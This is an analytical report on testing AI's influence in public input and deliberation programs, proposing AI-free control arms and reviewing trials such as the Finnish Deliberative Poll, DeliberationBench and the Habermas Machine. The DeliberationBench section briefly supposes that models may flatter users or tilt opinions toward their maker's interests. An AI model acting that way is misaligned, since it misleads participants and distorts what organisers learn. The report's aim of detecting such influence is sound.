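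It is harder to say what people were agreeing with, because OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the Spec. The ranker might therefore match the public even where the Spec's text is vague or supports a different ranking. OpenAI's staff know what the Spec is supposed to mean. They could not rank hundreds of thousands of replies, but they could rank the replies to a random sample of 400 requests without seeing the model's rankings. Comparing the staff's rankings with the public's would measure agreement with a human reading of the Spec to within about 4 points, without new participants.

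### Two routes from answers to rules

OpenAI has already tried something close to an AI-free arm at the next stage, where it turned disagreements into proposed changes.

In the fully automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in where people disagreed with the ranker. It proposed new wording for the Spec, and the ranker re-ranked the replies using it. OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the public's. It tried this with large batches of conversations and with one conversation at a time, and the two versions produced many of the same proposals.

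On the human-first route, a researcher read the participants' preferences and then suggested changes. A reasoning model checked whether their written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each suggestion.

The researcher noticed things the model missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one person can't read everything once there are many more than 1,000 participants, which is OpenAI's main argument for automation.

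This is useful evidence that the choice of analyst affects which rules come out, but the comparison is partial. AI checked the human route, so neither route was free of AI. A single researcher's insight might reflect that person's skill more than any general advantage of people over models. Both routes also started from the same AI-written replies, so the comparison can't measure the influence of those replies. The automated route used the ranker to test its proposals, so a quirk in how the ranker applied the Spec could have affected both the problem and the solution.

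A fuller test could use the existing data. Several researchers would each draft changes without AI, and OpenAI would run the automated route several times with different models. It would then mix the proposals and ask participants which they supported. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to participants in 2025, but later work by Hitzig and colleagues shows that it could have. Their follow-up included 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones.

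That follow-up also gives some reassurance about another AI step, the merging of criteria. After language models removed unusable criteria from the dataset, they helped human reviewers merge the rest, an average of 15 per request, into a core of about four. Hitzig and colleagues used both the long and the short lists to predict how people would rank three replies: the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewritten versions of it. Merging did not make the predictions worse. For pairs of replies, they matched the crowd's overall order 75% of the time with the long list and 76% with the short one. However, minority views can disappear without affecting the crowd's average, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views.

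People at OpenAI made the final decisions at a meeting, where they adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. The company's doubt about the legitimacy of a heavily automated process still applies to everything before that meeting, because the automated parts are harder for people to interpret. Higher agreement with the ranker would not settle this doubt, because a participant who wants to know why a proposal reached the meeting can question a researcher but has to take a model's explanation largely on trust.

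### From ranking risks to Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's first exercise for OpenAI was much simpler. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure as AI is made safe for the public, then ranked one another's endings on the website AllOurIdeas. The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that the top-ranked answer was to avoid relying too much on systems that even researchers do not fully understand. Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI. As in the vote on Claude's constitution, ordinary people wrote and ranked the statements.

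The Global Dialogues, which the project launched in February 2025, are far broader. They run on Remesh, a text-based discussion platform, and recruit through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists seven rounds, each with between 971 and 1,280 participants from roughly 55 to 65 countries, for a total of 7,522 people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports more than 10,000 people in six dialogues in 2025 alone. The larger number may include people whose answers did not reach the dataset. A trial would need to settle this, because an intention-to-treat comparison has to count everyone assigned to an arm.

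On Remesh, participants receive messages, answer polls and reply to open questions, then vote on other people's replies. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes a typical live session with about 30 open questions, 30 messages and 5 polls. There are too many replies for everyone to vote on them all, so software estimates the missing votes from the pattern of votes cast. If 1,000 people each write one reply and vote on ten, they cast 10,000 of a possible million votes, and the software estimates the other 99%.

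In a live session, the estimates can influence the rest of the discussion, because participants see what share of the group agrees with their own reply and a selection of replies meant to represent the group. Konya and colleagues note that people who take part at their own pace see neither, though they still vote on replies from earlier participants. In both cases the two arms would need separate pools of replies. Otherwise people in the AI-free arm would read replies that the AI had helped to bring out.

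An AI-free arm couldn't simply drop the estimates, because each reply in the example above receives only about ten real votes, for a margin of error of around 31 points. The organisers could instead draw 40 replies at random and have each participant vote on 25 of them. Each reply would then get about 625 votes, and the margin would shrink to 4 points, but the other 960 people's replies would never be put to a vote. A simpler check, which needs no second arm, is to hide some of the real votes from the software and measure how well it predicts them.

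Translation is the other main AI step. Remesh advertises that it translates all replies into the researcher's language, and the Collective Intelligence Project lists "AI-enabled facilitated deliberation and translation" among its methods. If people vote on replies written in other languages, a translation error affects the votes as well as the analysis. Hadfield and Konya give the number of countries but not languages, so their figures do not show how much of each discussion was translated. An initial trial could randomly assign speakers of a few widely spoken languages to human or machine translation.

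The samples are large enough for a rough comparison. If a round of 1,000 people were split in half, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 6 points on a yes-or-no question. The margin grows if the organisers want the result to apply to the world's population, because some groups, especially rural people, are scarce in online samples. Hadfield and Konya calculate that, after weighting by country, gender and age, an average round is only as precise as a random sample of 189 people. The margin would then be about 14 points. Since the project asks some questions in every round, it could combine seven rounds to bring the unweighted margin down to just over 2 points.

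Those repeated questions will matter more under the project's plans for 2026, which include panels that follow the same people over time, more countries in the Global South and an annual index of trust in AI. In 2025, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives. If that figure rises in a year when Remesh changes its translation or estimation software, the new software could account for some of the increase. A small AI-free arm in every round, run the same way each year, would help distinguish a change in opinion from a change in the tools. The project has good reason to take this risk seriously, since it has warned that language models give fragile and biased results when used as judges.

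### What could take the AI's place

The table lists the programs in the order they appear above. Collective Constitutional AI and the Anthropic Public Record collected people's views without a language model, so the third column also describes how a trial could use each of them.

| Program | AI steps | Feasible AI-free replacement | Hardest step to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | None in collecting views; a language model applies the principles during training | None needed; its procedure could serve as an AI-free arm | Judging training examples against the principles |
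| Claude's interviews, 2025 | Drafting questions, interviewing, sorting answers, choosing quotations | Human interviewers and a fixed questionnaire within one panel; human coders | Interviewing in 70 languages |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | None in asking or answering the questions | None needed; its panel could supply the participants for a trial | None |
| Values cards, 2023 grant | Interviewing, writing the cards | Participants or human interviewers write the cards | Interviewing |
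| Collective Dialogues, 2023 grant | Estimating votes, drafting rules, rating how well answers justify them | People draft rules from the same popular answers | Estimating votes |
| Model Spec study, 2025 | Writing requests and replies, ranking by the Spec, proposing and checking changes, cleaning and merging criteria | People write some of the replies; staff rank a sample; several researchers draft changes | Ranking every reply by the Spec |
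| Risk-ranking assembly, 2023 | None in writing or ranking the statements | None needed | None |
| Global Dialogues, since 2025 | Estimating votes, selecting representative replies, translating | Real votes on fewer replies; human translators for a few languages | Translating replies while a live session is running |

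## What have comparisons with and without AI found so far?

In randomised trials, people's opinions have moved in the same directions whether a person or software ran the discussion. Chatting with a language model about a policy also moves opinions, and the shifts tend to resemble those in Deliberative Polls. But none of these trials tested a developer's own public input program, and the software that replaced human moderators relied mainly on fixed rules.

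### Software in place of a human moderator

The closest precedent for an AI-free arm comes from Finland. In November 2023, researchers from Åbo Akademi and Tampere University worked with Stanford, the Finnish parliament and the innovation fund Sitra to hold a Deliberative Poll on four citizens' initiatives, which are petitions that need 50,000 signatures. They invited a random sample of 30,000 Finns. Of the 2,333 who signed up, 671 took part, each for one weekend. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, describe how they drew lots to divide the participants into three arms:

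- 200 people met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators.
- 234 people met on Zoom with human moderators.
- 237 people met on the Stanford platform, which Meta's forums also use, with its automated moderator.

The Zoom arm makes the trial much more informative. With only the hotel and platform arms, researchers could not have separated the effect of the moderator from the effect of taking part online from home.

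The same human moderators worked in the hotel and on Zoom. After four training sessions, they had written instructions to step in only if the conversation dried up or someone dominated it, stayed silent or was disrespectful. The software followed roughly the same rules, so the comparison is a fair test of who should apply them, but it gives little evidence of what a skilled moderator could achieve with more freedom.

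Participants rated each initiative from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). These are the averages for all three arms together:

| Initiative | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised rooms for drug users | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Legalise cannabis, with age limits | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Abolish the annual tax on diesel vehicles | 6.1 | 4.9 |

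Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that opinions moved in the same direction in all three arms. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, a later conference abstract by Herne and Grönlund, mentions "slight differences" in how far opinions moved but concludes that the format did not affect the outcomes overall. None of these accounts gives the size of the differences.

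Satisfaction differed more clearly between the arms. In the hotel, 95% of participants were very or fairly satisfied with the event, compared with 93% on Zoom and 83% on the platform. The 10-point gap between the two online arms has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the hotel, 70% were *very* satisfied, compared with 46% on Zoom and 39% on the platform. Most of the drop in very satisfied participants came with the move online, while most of the drop in those at least fairly satisfied came with the switch from Zoom to the platform.

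Part of the gap may reflect how people feel about software running a discussion, regardless of how well it does so. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) call the public's scepticism about such uses an "AI penalty" in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*. The platform also differs from Zoom in its speaking queue and short turns, which some people may have disliked even if a human had enforced them.

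The 83% may be too high. The platform's records, published by Gelauff and colleagues, list 266 people in its Finnish rooms, 29 more than Grönlund and colleagues count in that arm. Some of the 29 may be people who logged in twice under different names. But if all 29 were dissatisfied participants who left before the final survey, the satisfied share would be 74%. The other two arms presumably lost people too, so a fair comparison would need the number originally assigned to each arm.

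An earlier study, *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023), was more encouraging about satisfaction. It found participants on the platform about as satisfied as those at an in-person event on a comparable topic. But it compared separate events with different people, whereas the Finnish organisers assigned people at random.

Mirko Reul and colleagues tested the platform in harder conditions in Nepal in May 2025. They assigned people to discuss agricultural policy either in person or on an audio-only version of the platform. The audio-only version hosted 268 people for 90 minutes. Gelauff and colleagues, who include one of the Nepal trial's researchers, say that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal. It is hard to judge how closely they hold without knowing the size of the differences.

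The Nepalese trial also used less AI than its organisers probably intended. It ran during the year when a fault hid the platform's prompts, so no participant saw any of the neglected arguments the AI had picked out. In Finland the prompts worked, but they were still a small part of the event.

In both countries, the trials mainly compared human moderators with timers and queues. This is somewhat reassuring for Meta, because keeping the queue in both arms of a trial is unlikely to distort the results much. A moderator who only manages turns adds no arguments, and in Finland everyone's arguments came from the same briefing, the same experts and the other people in the group, so a large effect from the moderator would have been surprising. The findings don't carry over to a model that interviews people or writes the options they choose between, because generative AI can supply arguments itself.

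### How large a difference could a trial miss?

In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, the Finnish team of Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues hypothesized that neither opinion changes nor learning would differ between the three formats. An ordinary significance test can't confirm either hypothesis, because the trial may have missed a difference.

If changes in individual ratings varied as much in Finland as in Meta's 2023 forum, a comparison of the two online arms would, by a rough calculation, have a margin of error of at least 0.5 to 0.7 points on each initiative. Average support for legalising cannabis rose by 1.2 points across the arms. If it had risen by 1.5 points on Zoom and 0.9 on the platform, the trial could easily have missed the difference, even though the rise on Zoom would have been two-thirds larger.

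The charity Nesta faced the same limit in 2025, when it compared 18 online workshops with 18 in-person ones. The workshops were all about AI in public services, lasted three and a half hours and followed the same design. Nesta found no evidence that meeting in person was better. This challenges a common belief among practitioners, but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either format.

Organisers also have a financial reason to welcome a finding of no difference. In Lovio's article, Kaisa Herne calls the Finnish results particularly promising because automated moderation is considerably cheaper. She may well be right that automated moderation is good enough, but to show this, a trial would need an equivalence margin, for example 0.3 points on the 10-point scale.

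### What a chat with a language model does to opinions

*DeliberationBench* tested AI more like the kind that developers use to collect opinions. Its 4,088 American participants each rated the proposals on one topic before and after chatting with one of six models. The control group, a quarter of the sample, chatted about travel. The 65 proposals came from four Deliberative Polls, with 34 from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots.

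The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1. The researchers did not tell them to persuade anyone. In the policy chats, their only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, and participants received an opening message, which they could edit, asking the model to be a discussion partner. These chats lasted ten minutes on average. The main results were:

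| | Questions about AI | Other US policy questions |
|---|---|---|
| People who said the chat had changed their views | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Average size of individual change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Link with opinion shifts in the Deliberative Polls | p = .01 | p = .02 |
| The same link in the travel group | p = .26 | p = .46 |
| Change in the standard deviation of opinions | +0.10 | +0.11 |

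The ten-minute chat accounts for only part of the 1.30-point change on AI questions. The figure is the average size of people's before-and-after changes, regardless of direction. If one person moves from 4 to 6 and another from 6 to 4, the average change is 2 points even though average support hasn't moved. People also answer the same question slightly differently on different occasions, and they would have done so after chatting about travel. The 1.30 points include this variation because nobody has subtracted the travel group's change.

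Support for a proposal tended to shift in the same direction in the chats as in the Deliberative Polls. Judging by the p-values, this pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, but measuring how close the match is would require a correlation coefficient.

The travel group showed no clear link, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered and that using a chatbot wasn't enough on its own. However, the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its average changes were about 1.7 times as noisy, and a real but weak link would have been harder to see. A more convincing test would subtract the travel group's change on each proposal from the discussion group's, then compare the difference with the polls.

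Opinions on the AI questions also became more spread out after the chats. The standard deviation rose by 0.10 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The increase was statistically significant on its own, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = .07), so the chats may not have caused it.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans followed a similar pattern, narrowing by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changing in the chats (+0.03, p = .71). *DeliberationBench* suggests that the models might have told people what they wanted to hear, though it did not test this. Hearing the other side's arguments from a chatbot may also have less effect than hearing them from a neighbour who believes them.

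For a public input program, the spread of opinion can matter as much as the average. A company that reports the share of people who strongly oppose an idea could get a different figure from the chats than from a Deliberative Poll, even if average support were the same in both.

### Benign influence or a shared tilt?

The link with the polls may have a reassuring explanation. Deliberative Polls give people balanced information and time to think, and perhaps a ten-minute chat has some of the same effect. The link held among supporters of different parties and people with different starting opinions, so it doesn't seem to come from one political camp. If this explanation is right, an AI interviewer might shift people's answers towards what they would think after learning more. Some organisers would consider that an improvement, but a survey meant to record what people think now would still be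 measuring something else.

Less reassuringly, the models may share a bias that happens to agree with the polls on many questions. A correlation can't rule this out, because it isn't affected by a shift that is the same on every question. For example, say there are three proposals to give chatbots more freedom. A Deliberative Poll changes average support for them by −1, 0 and +1 points, and chats with a model change it by −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 points. The correlation is perfect, but the chats have made people half a point more permissive than the poll did on every proposal.

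The benchmark isn't free of AI either. Meta's 2023 forum ran on a platform that used AI to select which neglected arguments to include in some of the prompts. The AI's role was small, so it probably explains little of the match, but for the questions about chatbots, *DeliberationBench* compared heavy use of AI with light use.

The overall pattern fits the benign reading somewhat better, since a tilt unrelated to the merits of the proposals would have to match the poll results by coincidence on both AI and ordinary politics. But developers make decisions about specific questions, such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations or imitate humans. A model could be even-handed on dozens of questions and still be biased on the two or three that affect its maker's profits. *DeliberationBench* recommends investigating large differences question by question, and describes those that benefit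 the model's maker as especially worrying.

An AI company that doubts its model's neutrality could have a competitor's model conduct half of the interviews. Anthropic, for instance, could use a Google model alongside Claude. This would reveal a bias that only one of the models has, such as favoring its maker's products, but not one that both share.

The results suggest that shared biases are a realistic worry. *DeliberationBench* found no significant difference in how the six models changed people's opinions on 11 of the 12 topics. The exception was American emissions targets, but one significant result in 12 tests could easily be due to chance. Earlier work cited in the study also shows that the political biases of different models are highly correlated.

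Here too, similar results don't prove equal effects. Only about 40 people discussed any given topic with any given model, so a gap of half a point between two models on a single proposal could easily have gone undetected. The six models were all current in 2025, and the researchers describe their findings as a snapshot. Even if two models have different effects, a rival's model would be no substitute for an AI-free arm, because comparing the models shows how much those effects differ but not which model, if either, leaves people's opinions unchanged.

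A program that asks only whether people liked the interviewer would also learn very little about its influence. Participants rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of the qualities they were asked to judge, and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, but their opinions still moved by similar amounts.

### A chatbot against a sheet of questions

The experiment with reflective questions by Li and colleagues, published in October 2026, is a better model for an AI-free arm. The researchers turned the chatbot's instructions into a written exercise. People in both arms had to state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The irrelevant video lasted as long as the two exercises, so no arm started the discussion sooner than the others.

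The researchers also kept the arms apart afterwards, by forming each group of three from people in the same arm. Someone who had used the written questions therefore never heard arguments that another member had worked out with the chatbot. The arms ended with almost identical amounts of opinion change, but they took different routes:

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
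| Average change before the discussion, on a seven-point scale | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change by the end | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

If the researchers had stopped after the seven minutes, they would have concluded that the chatbot changed more minds than either alternative, but the other two arms had caught up by the end. Li and colleagues think the chatbot gave people an early experience of deliberation, which everyone else then got from the real discussion. They take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

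Anthropic's interviews have no group discussion afterwards that could even out Claude's effect on people's opinions, so the first two rows of the table are a better guide to them than the last. A trial of Claude as an interviewer would need to measure people's opinions immediately after the interview, and preferably again a few weeks later to see whether any difference lasts.

The chatbot also seems to have improved the discussions. The researchers scored each group's conversation on a standard index based on behaviors such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups in the chatbot arm scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than groups in either of the other arms, which means about 62% of them scored above the median group in the video arm. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had started with opposing views.

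The model that scored the conversations, Google's Gemma 4, was also the model behind the chatbot. If people picked up some of the chatbot's habits of argument in those seven minutes, they might have scored higher for sounding like it. The researchers compared the scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and both checks supported the scores. Human coders who don't know which arm a conversation came from could score a larger sample and remove most of the remaining doubt.

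The written exercise lowered people's ratings of their own understanding. People who completed it also took positions about 0.14 standard deviations more extreme than those who had watched the video, and they felt less empathy for their opponents than people in the chatbot arm did.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having a conversation, because only the chatbot responded to what people wrote. Adding a group that talked with a human would separate them. Li and colleagues also designed their chatbot to be neutral and to avoid supplying facts, and they warn that their results don't apply to an ordinary commercial model. An AI interviewer that chooses its own follow-up questions is somewhere between their chatbot and a commercial model.

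### AI that writes on a group's behalf

The best-known comparison between AI and people in this field is already history. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements meant to express what a group has in common. It works in four steps:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
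3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from those predicted rankings.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The machine took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process than before it.

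Endorsement is a demanding test for human mediators, though, because the second model had learned from participants' own rankings to predict which statements they would like. A mediator who writes one statement has to compete with the best of 32. When the researchers removed different parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed the most. A fairer AI-free arm could therefore include an election, with several people each drafting a statement and the group voting on the drafts.

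High endorsement can also hide a change in how much weight different views get. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, but after the round of criticism it gave minority opinions more than their share. Some organisers might want to protect minorities in this way, but they would presumably prefer to make that decision themselves, and they could not have detected the change from a satisfaction score.

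In their 2026 assessment, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, several of the machine's creators see its main promise in speed, fairness and scale, and put less weight on whether it outperforms human mediators. They note that there has been relatively little research on how well language models do such tasks, despite much speculation. They also acknowledge that a system whose output nobody can fully predict or explain may lack democratic legitimacy. The language models inside the machine are now more than two years old, so its lead over human mediators is a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

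A newer Finnish experiment has a design that the developers could copy. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, describe a randomised trial from spring 2026 in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied two AI steps independently, which gives four arms:

| | No AI in combining the group's views | AI helps combine the group's views |
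|---|---|---|
| **No AI in learning about the topic** | AI-free | Combining only |
| **AI helps students learn about the topic** | Learning only | Both |

Their abstract describes the design and the planned measures, which include knowledge, attitudes and trust, but gives no results. The design is efficient because every student counts in two comparisons. To measure the effect of AI in learning, the researchers can compare the whole bottom row with the whole top row, about 200 students in each. They can then use the same students to compare the two columns. Two separate trials would need twice as many people for the same precision.

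The design can also show whether the two uses of AI reinforce each other, for instance because a model that helped students learn about a topic later identifies its own arguments in what they say. This is harder to detect than the effect of either use alone because the estimate is a difference between two differences. Its margin of error is twice as wide, so a program would need four times as many participants to measure it as precisely.

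## What if people in the AI-free arm need AI, or use it anyway?

Some people can't take part without AI, because it captions the discussion for them or reads the questions aloud. Others don't need it but will open a chatbot on their phone anyway. Organisers should first plan for the people who need assistive tools, because several measures against private AI use also block dictation software and screen readers.

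### The aids people would lose

In Anthropic's interviews, a mute office worker in Ukraine described building a text-to-speech bot with Claude and using it to talk to friends almost live. An American tradesworker with a learning disorder had always wanted to code but could never write code correctly without AI. These stories come from Claude users and were picked out with Claude's help, so they can't show how many participants in a public input program would need such aids. But they suggest that some people may be unable to take part without a tool that organisers regard as a convenience.

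| AI aid | Who may depend on it | Substitute | What the substitute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live captions | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people | A captioner who types along, or a sign-language interpreter | Each room needs its own, booked in advance |
| Speech-to-text | People who can't type or who struggle with spelling | A scribe | Another person hears the answers |
| Text-to-speech for talking | People who can't speak | An older speech synthesiser without AI, or an assistant who reads out typed words | The assistant's voice and timing may affect how others respond |
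| Image description | Blind and partially sighted people | Descriptions written in advance, or a reader | Written descriptions can't answer questions |
| Plain-language rewriting | People with intellectual disabilities, people who read little | An easy-to-read edition | It can't simplify what others say during the discussion |
| Spoken questions | People who read little, blind people | Recordings, or an interviewer who reads aloud | A recording can't explain a word |
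| Translation | People who don't speak the program's language | A translator or interpreter | Quality varies with the person as well as the language |

Organisers can't choose the substitute for a whole group. Many deaf people don't sign, for example, and an interpreter is no use to them.

People may also be more guarded when dictating to a human scribe than when dictating to software in private. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites research in which most respondents were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person, particularly about sensitive topics. If only the AI-free arm has scribes, a difference between the arms could come from the loss of privacy.

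Some barriers have nothing to do with AI. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that online deliberation can exclude people whose impairments the software doesn't accommodate. Their platform has no text chat, because early tests suggested chat would distract people. A participant who can't speak therefore needs a text-to-speech device, and the usual 45-second turn is short for someone who has to type every sentence. The platform enlarges only the current speaker, so a sign-language interpreter who joined the session would appear as a thumbnail. Organisers can lengthen the turns and put the interpreter on a separate video call, and they should make any such changes in both arms.

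### What law and research ethics require

The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines a reasonable accommodation as a change that is necessary and appropriate in a particular case and doesn't impose a disproportionate or undue burden. Denying one counts as discrimination. The convention also directs governments to urge private companies to make the services they offer the public accessible, including online services.

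The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds the governments that have ratified it, not companies. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it. Meta's or Anthropic's legal duties to a participant therefore depend mostly on national law, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act.

The convention doesn't require the aid to be AI. A deaf participant with a competent human captioner already has an accommodation, so organisers may switch off the automatic captions. If the captioner is late or can't keep up, organisers need to switch the captions back on so the participant can follow, even if this makes the experiment less clean. It would be hard to call this an undue burden when the same software is already running in the next room.

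The Common Rule, the main set of American research ethics rules, applies to research that the federal government funds or conducts, and many universities hold their other studies to similar standards. It may not cover a company that surveys its own users. Under the rule, researchers must minimize risks, select participants fairly and explain foreseeable risks before people consent. Participants can refuse or leave without penalty.

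The consent form for an AI-free arm should say which aids people might lose and what they would get instead. The form has to be accessible, and anyone who leaves because a substitute failed should still receive their payment. Admitting only people who need no aids would be unfair, even though it would make the trial tidier, and the results would not cover the participants for whom AI may matter most.

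### Who stays away from each arm

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for more AI because deliberative events rarely go beyond a few hundred people and complicated policy material puts those with less education or time at a disadvantage. They say language models can translate, simplify and help people express their views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, expects AI to make structured discussion possible for tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, though he doubts that democratic institutions are ready to govern it.

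If AI tools let a wider range of people take part, an AI-free arm will include a narrower group, and its answers may differ for that reason alone. This is a good argument against running a whole program without AI, but a weaker one against a trial, where the AI-free arm can be small and the rest of the program still uses AI.

AI hasn't yet brought in everyone either. It can translate and simplify language, but that doesn't help people who are never invited. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 67% of participants in one of its dialogues were under 35, and that everyone needed reliable internet access. OpenAI found that most of its grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology.

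Mentioning AI also puts some people off. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising arguments or translating. Each person read six randomly assigned descriptions, three with AI doing the task and three with humans doing it. When humans did the task, 47% were willing to take part, compared with 40% when AI did. The drop was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI. Of the 761 people who firmly rejected at least one AI version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

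Respondents were answering about hypothetical events, so real attendance might fall by more or less. But even a modest gap could distort a trial about AI. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people to each arm and name the arm in the invitation. In line with the German figures, 474 accept the AI-free version and 400 accept the AI-supported one. If support for giving chatbots more freedom is 2 points lower among the 74 extra people than among everyone else, the AI-free arm's average will be about 0.3 points lower (2 × 74 ÷ 474) before anyone has seen any AI.

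AI interviews may deter fewer people. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that, of 66 people who completed AI interviews about software engineering, 44% rated the absence of a human researcher positively and 11% negatively. Those figures exclude anyone who disliked the idea enough to stay away. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* does not settle how AI interviews affect response rates.

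Organisers can keep differences in who accepts from affecting the comparison by sending everyone the same invitation, which describes both arms, and randomly assigning only people who agree to join either one. The trial will still miss people who refuse any chance of using AI and people who refuse any chance of going without it. To find out how many there are, organisers could invite a separate random sample, promising each person one arm or the other, and count the acceptances.

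### Three ways to protect people who need AI

Organisers could exempt individuals, keep certain aids in both arms, or give the AI-free arm its AI later.

An exemption lets a participant in the AI-free arm keep an AI aid they need, and analysts still count that person in the AI-free arm. Moving everyone with such a need to the AI-supported arm would undo the random assignment, because disabled people would be concentrated there. Organisers should ask about needs before drawing lots, because people who miss out on the chatbot might otherwise say they need it. Organisers can then draw lots separately among people with and without such needs, which gives both arms similar numbers of each.

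Exemptions work well when people answer alone, but in a group discussion, a participant who gets arguments from a chatbot can pass them on to everybody else. If one person in ten has an exemption, a randomly chosen group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one exempt person. Putting all the exempt people in one group would keep those arguments out of the other groups, but it would also segregate disabled participants, which is worse.

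The alternative is to withhold only AI that affects content by suggesting arguments, summarising the discussion or trying to persuade. Both arms keep AI that helps people take part, such as captions and dictation, so nobody has to disclose a disability to get it. A hard-of-hearing person who would never ask for special treatment gets captions too.

The trial then can't measure the effect of the shared aids. If the captions garble a regional accent in both arms, the comparison won't reveal it. This matters most in languages that speech recognition handles badly. In 2023, one of OpenAI's grant teams had trouble transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major languages of the Philippines. Organisers would need to test current software rather than assume that captions are equally good everywhere. They should also list the shared aids in their report, so that nobody takes "AI-free"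 to mean free of all AI.

Organisers could give everyone AI after the first measurement. For example, after the final survey of a Community Forum, the AI-free arm could get the briefing chatbot and answer some of the questions again. This seems fair and suits participants who just want to try the tools, but it doesn't help a blind participant who couldn't read the briefing before the survey. It also ends the comparison, because once both arms have used AI, nobody can tell whether an early difference would have lasted. If organisers plan a follow-up survey a few weeks later, they should wait until it is over before giving the AI-free arm access.

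For most programs the best arrangement is to keep access aids in both arms and exempt the few people whose aid also affects content.

### When simplifying changes the question

Plain-language rewriting is hard to classify. For example, one proposal in Meta's 2023 forum was that chatbots should use past conversations if users know and can delete them. A model asked to simplify this might write, "Chatbots can remember what you said before," which leaves out both safeguards. A reader could then be rating something closer to the forum's rival proposal, which had neither.

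Enríquez and colleagues suggest that AI should make information easier to reach without taking over the deliberation, a principle that helps with many such cases. Rewriting a text makes it easier to read but also takes over some of the deliberation. To shorten a text, someone has to decide which details the reader can do without, and in a debate about AI, people may disagree about those details. Image descriptions raise the same problem. "A man wearing glasses" accurately describes a photo but omits the small light showing that the glasses are recording.

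Help with wording an answer is just as awkward. Someone with a severe language impairment may be unable to express a view without it, but it might change a fluent writer's view.

Organisers can remove most of the difficulty by preparing a plain-language version of the briefing in advance. A model may write the draft. An editor then checks that it keeps every condition in the original, and people who rely on plain language test it. Both arms get the identical text, so it is fixed material like the rest of the briefing. Organisers can't simplify participants' remarks before a discussion takes place, so using AI to do this live counts as AI that affects content, and only people with an exemption would have it.

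They can also test whether the rewriting changes opinions. Fluent readers can read either version, so a survey could randomly show each of them the original or the simplified text and compare their ratings. With 2,000 people reading each version, and a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the margin of error on the difference in average ratings would be about 0.2 points. That is small enough to test whether the averages differ by less than 0.3 points. The editor's check would still be necessary, because a simplified text that passed this test could mislead people who read with difficulty and can't fill gaps from general knowledge as easily.

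### AI on the participant's own phone

If Anthropic drew an AI-free arm from Claude's users, they would have the AI a browser tab away.

How many participants would use AI anyway depends heavily on where they are recruited. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 on two websites that pay people for online tasks. They flagged participants who admitted using a language model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, which the Collective Intelligence Project uses, and 84% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

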